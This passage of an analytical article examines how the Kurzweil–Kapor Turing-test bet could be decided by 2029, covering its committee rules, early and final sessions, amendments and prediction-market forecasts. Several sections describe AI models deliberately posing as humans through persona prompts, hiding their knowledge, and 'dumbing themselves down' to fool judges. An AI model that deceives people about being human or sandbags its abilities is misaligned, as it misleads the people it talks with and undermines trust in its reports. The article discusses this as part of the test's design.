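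*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in written answers to questions about short stories. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's answers from human ones with 93% accuracy, while people did only slightly better than chance. The bet's judges would have to notice such differences unaided.

More time helps only if judges look for the right things. A judge who believes that slang proves a candidate is human will grow more confident with every slangy message, so a two-hour interview would make the mistake worse. Hardly any judges have tried checking earlier answers for contradictions. In the Finnish test, judges relied mainly on the earlier conversation in 9 of 178 judgements. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would run to about 176 messages, giving a judge far more to check.

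Jones and Bergen call for tests of an hour or several hours, with judges who are experts in AI or psychology. They also suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Expertise may not help, since people in their experiments who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were no more accurate. Zhao and colleagues did find that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but only when asked to find the machine's answer rather than the human's. Neither group tested specialists. Kapor's best remaining hope is therefore a skilled judge who uses the full two hours to cross-examine the Computer, which none of these experiments tried.

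## How the bet could be decided by the end of 2029

Kurzweil wins if a Computer passes the bet's own test before the end of 2029; otherwise, Kapor wins. No published experiment can settle the bet, however well the machines do in it. The prediction in Kapor and Kurzweil's (2002) *By 2029 no computer* could mean that the deadline is the start of 2029, but the detailed rules give Kurzweil the whole year. Nobody has publicly reported holding or planning a session yet.

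### The Committee and the Long Now Foundation

Kurzweil or someone he designates takes one of the Committee's three seats, and Kapor or someone he designates takes another. Under the rules that KurzweilAI published, those two choose a third member who can represent a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree on anyone, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member.

The Foundation also fills either man's seat if neither he nor a designee is available. It must do its best to find the person who most closely represents his views as stated in his 2002 essay, so a stand-in for Kapor would have to rely on views written down two decades before ChatGPT.

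The Committee's main duty is to prevent cheating. It also specifies the equipment and writes the instructions for the judges, the foils and the Computer. None of this counts as amending the rules, so the Committee has a lot of freedom. It could, for example, delay everyone's messages by a few seconds or tell the judges that exactly one candidate is a machine.

The rules don't specify how the Committee votes. If a majority is enough, the third member decides every question the two sides disagree on, including whether the judges should be experts. If the Committee must be unanimous, either side can delay a session by refusing to agree. The members are supposed to write their own procedure for breaking deadlocks, but they could deadlock over that too. Delay favours Kapor, who wins if the Committee is still arguing on 31 December 2029, but he would gain little because nobody would take that result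 as evidence about machines.

### An early session

Kurzweil, his designee, any other member of the Committee, or the Foundation may call a session at any time, and whoever calls it selects or provides the Computer. A failed session does not end the bet, so Kapor would gain nothing by calling one himself and entering a weak machine.

A Committee member who calls an early session must provide or raise the money for it. The cost need not be very high. A session of three trials takes 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils' time. Paying everyone $100 an hour would cost $12,600, plus equipment and organisation. Specialist judges might charge more, although some would probably take part for free.

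An early session gives Kurzweil an extra attempt. The Foundation may refuse to hold more than two before the final one if it finds that more would be an excessive administrative burden, so he can count on about three attempts in all. Suppose that the Committee requires a Computer to pass two of the three trials in a session. A perfect imitator then has a 59% chance in one session. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent sessions is:

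1 − (1 − 0.593)³ ≈ 93%

Extra sessions raise the chance of passing from 4% to 12% for a machine that each judge takes for human only 30% of the time. Under this pass rule, they therefore help a good machine much more than a poor one. They also let Kurzweil learn which questions expose a machine while there is still time to prepare another. It is a little surprising that he hasn't called a session, although a public failure would be embarrassing and models have been improving quickly enough to make waiting attractive.

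### The final session

The rules treat a final session in 2029 as certain, but they set no date for it. They exempt a Committee member who calls it from funding it, but don't name anyone else to pay. The Foundation seems the obvious candidate, as administrator. The rules also leave unclear who calls the final session, and so who picks the Computer. Kurzweil could avoid a dispute by calling it himself, since he has the strongest reason to find the best machine available.

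If nobody holds the session, Kapor wins under a literal reading of the rules. Kurzweil could fairly object that the Foundation had denied him his test, but the rules offer him no remedy. The main practical risk is starting too late, because the Committee has to recruit judges and foils who don't know one another, test its equipment and run at least three trials. A session in December 2029 would leave hardly any time to repeat a trial after a technical failure or a case of cheating.

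### A concession

Either man could also concede. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, thought this was the most likely way for the question to be settled. Another expected the Foundation to organise a test in 2029 at the latest. Neither claimed to have inside knowledge.

Kapor wins by default if no Computer passes, so a concession by Kurzweil would only bring that result forward. A concession by Kapor would reverse it. The rules contain no procedure for such a concession, and on a strict reading Kurzweil still wouldn't have won, because no Computer would have passed. The Foundation would probably accept the concession anyway, since both bettors would agree. Only the Electronic Frontier Foundation would lose out, because it wouldn't receive the donation.

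Kapor's current opinion is therefore important, but his last known public comment on the bet is his dismissal of Eugene Goostman in 2014. He still discusses AI publicly, for example in The Road to Accountable AI's *Mitch Kapor* (2025), a podcast interview released on 4 December.

In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that a valid test must last for hours and that convincing someone might take days or weeks. He also said that the judge must be fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do, and that even an average engineer might not be good enough. As an example of a weakness, he described a model that could work out how many legs ten elephants have but not how many eleven have. Current models can answer such questions, but his opinion about judges still applies. If he holds to it on the Committee, both sides will want expert judges, which would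 make the test harder for the Computer he is betting on.

By March 2025 Kurzweil was more confident. When a technology podcast host asked him about the bet (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025), he said he had always expected about five years in which some people would say that machines were passing and others wouldn't believe it. He said that period had begun and that everyone would agree by 2029. He saw no reason to change his date and called it one of the more conservative predictions. He also said machines still had to master a consistent personality, which fits his 2002 warning that a machine would have to keep up an invented past.

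However, general agreement that machines can pass the test will not help Kurzweil win the bet unless Kapor also agrees. Even if he is right that almost everyone will accept this by 2029, he could still lose because nobody ran the test.

### Changing the rules

Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the rules if they both agree. If either is unavailable, the Committee can amend them instead, and the other man may no longer have a veto. Amendments are allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if they conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. KurzweilAI's 2020 copy of the rules contains no amendments, and neither man has announced one since.

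Each ground could apply to a real problem. The rules are arguably inconsistent because they treat a pass as proof that judges can't "reliably" unmask the machine, but don't say how many trials it must pass. The ranking is arguably unfair because even a real person in the Computer's place would often fail it. The definition of a Human may be infeasible if it excludes everyone who uses a chatbot to think through a problem. Kapor could readily agree to fix the definition, which affects both sides, but he has less reason to soften the ranking.

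The two men could probably also postpone the deadline if a session could not be organised in time. Kapor would again have to agree, and he would be giving up an almost certain win.

### Machines that fail by being unlike people

The remaining ground, Turing's intent, is the most likely to cause a serious dispute. A very capable model could fail because it answers too quickly, knows too much, or admits to being an AI because its developers trained it to be honest. Kurzweil's supporters could then say that the judges had identified the machine by its strengths. A test of intelligence is flawed if it rejects a candidate for being too intelligent, and the rules allow an amendment where they conflict with the aim of detecting human-level intelligence. One trader on Manifold recalled someone suggesting that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory over a machine that was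 not "dumb enough".

That trader rejected the suggestion, because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human being precisely. The essay supports this reading, since Kapor begins by defining the essence of the test as whether a computer can "successfully impersonate a human". He then requires that it communicate "at least as competently as a person". A superhuman machine could do that without resembling anyone, but passing that way would be hard to reconcile with his opening definition.

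Turing's paper doesn't help Kurzweil much either. Turing considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called the objection strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. On this view, passing is good evidence of intelligence, though an intelligent machine could still fail. The bet is about whether a machine passes, so even a brilliant machine wouldn't win it for Kurzweil if it failed the test.

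Kurzweil seems to accept this. He told TWiT that a machine that did four days' work in 40 seconds would give itself away, so "it has to dumb itself down". He described this as part of the task and did not complain about the rules. He had also said in 2002 that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass. These statements make it difficult for him to argue later that the need for disguise is unfair, and Kapor's side has the better argument.

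The dispute may never arise, because whoever calls a session can enter a model prepared for it. The same trader on Manifold predicted that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under a literal reading of the rules. The UC San Diego experiments are strong evidence against this, since ordinary models posed as people for up to 15 minutes with only a prompt. Preparing GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt roughly doubled its win rate.

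A developer can slow a model's replies with a few lines of code, but disguising its knowledge for two hours is harder, because each of the model's answers must fit what its invented person would know and stay consistent with earlier answers. A company could also forbid customers from using its best model to impersonate people, or train the model to refuse. Kurzweil could then use a model such as LLaMa, which Meta released in a form that others can retrain, though it might be less capable than the company's.

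### The forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about who will win. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*. By October 2025, 525 users had taken part, and the forecast was an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test before 2030.

Traders on Manifold have been much less confident. Its main market is on whether AI will pass the "Longbets version" of the test by the end of 2029. It stood at 58% in April 2025, according to a link on Manifold's *AGI When?*, and at 52% that November, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing*. The latest available figure, from Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, is 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, has the clearest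 terms. It pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won the bet. It stood at 60% in July 2025.

| Date | Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold | AI passes the Longbets version by the end of 2029 | 58% |
| July 2025 | Manifold | The Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won | 60% |
| October 2025 | Barnett | AI completes the bet's test before 2030 | 85% |
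| November 2025 | Manifold | AI passes the Longbets version by the end of 2029 | 52% |
| June 2026 | Accrue | AI passes the Longbets version by the end of 2029 | 54% |

The two sites were 33 points apart in October and November 2025, so timing does not explain the gap. Manifold's traders may have more doubts about the machines, or they may doubt that anyone will hold the test. We can't tell which from the prices, because someone who was sure that a session would take place and gave the Computer a 54% chance would reach the same figure as someone who gave the Computer an 85% chance but put the probability of a session at 64% (0.85 × 0.64 is about 0.54).

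If fear that the test won't be held were keeping the price down, the market that requires an announcement from the Foundation might trade lower than the main one. In July 2025 it traded slightly higher than the main market did that April or November. This suggests that traders aren't very worried about a missing test, but the evidence is weak because the announcement market is smaller and thinly traded, and the dates don't match.

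Even on Metaculus, a related forecast suggests doubt about whether a machine will be able to pass in time. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is not tied to the bet, and in October 2025 its estimate was 10 May 2029. If that date is the median, the 175 forecasters gave only slightly better than even odds that a machine would pass such a test by the end of 2029. That is hard to reconcile with 85% for the bet, unless forecasters think the bet's judges will be easier to fool. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

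Luck in the scoring could also explain some of the disagreement. A perfect imitator would have a 59% chance of passing one session under the two-out-of-three rule, so even a trader certain that machines will imitate people perfectly could reasonably pay little more than Manifold's price. A forecast of 85% makes sense if one pass is enough, if Kurzweil gets several sessions, or if the Computer seems more human than the foils. GPT-5 did seem more human than the foils in the 15-minute games, and a machine that kept up its win rate for two hours would pass about 81% of sessions.
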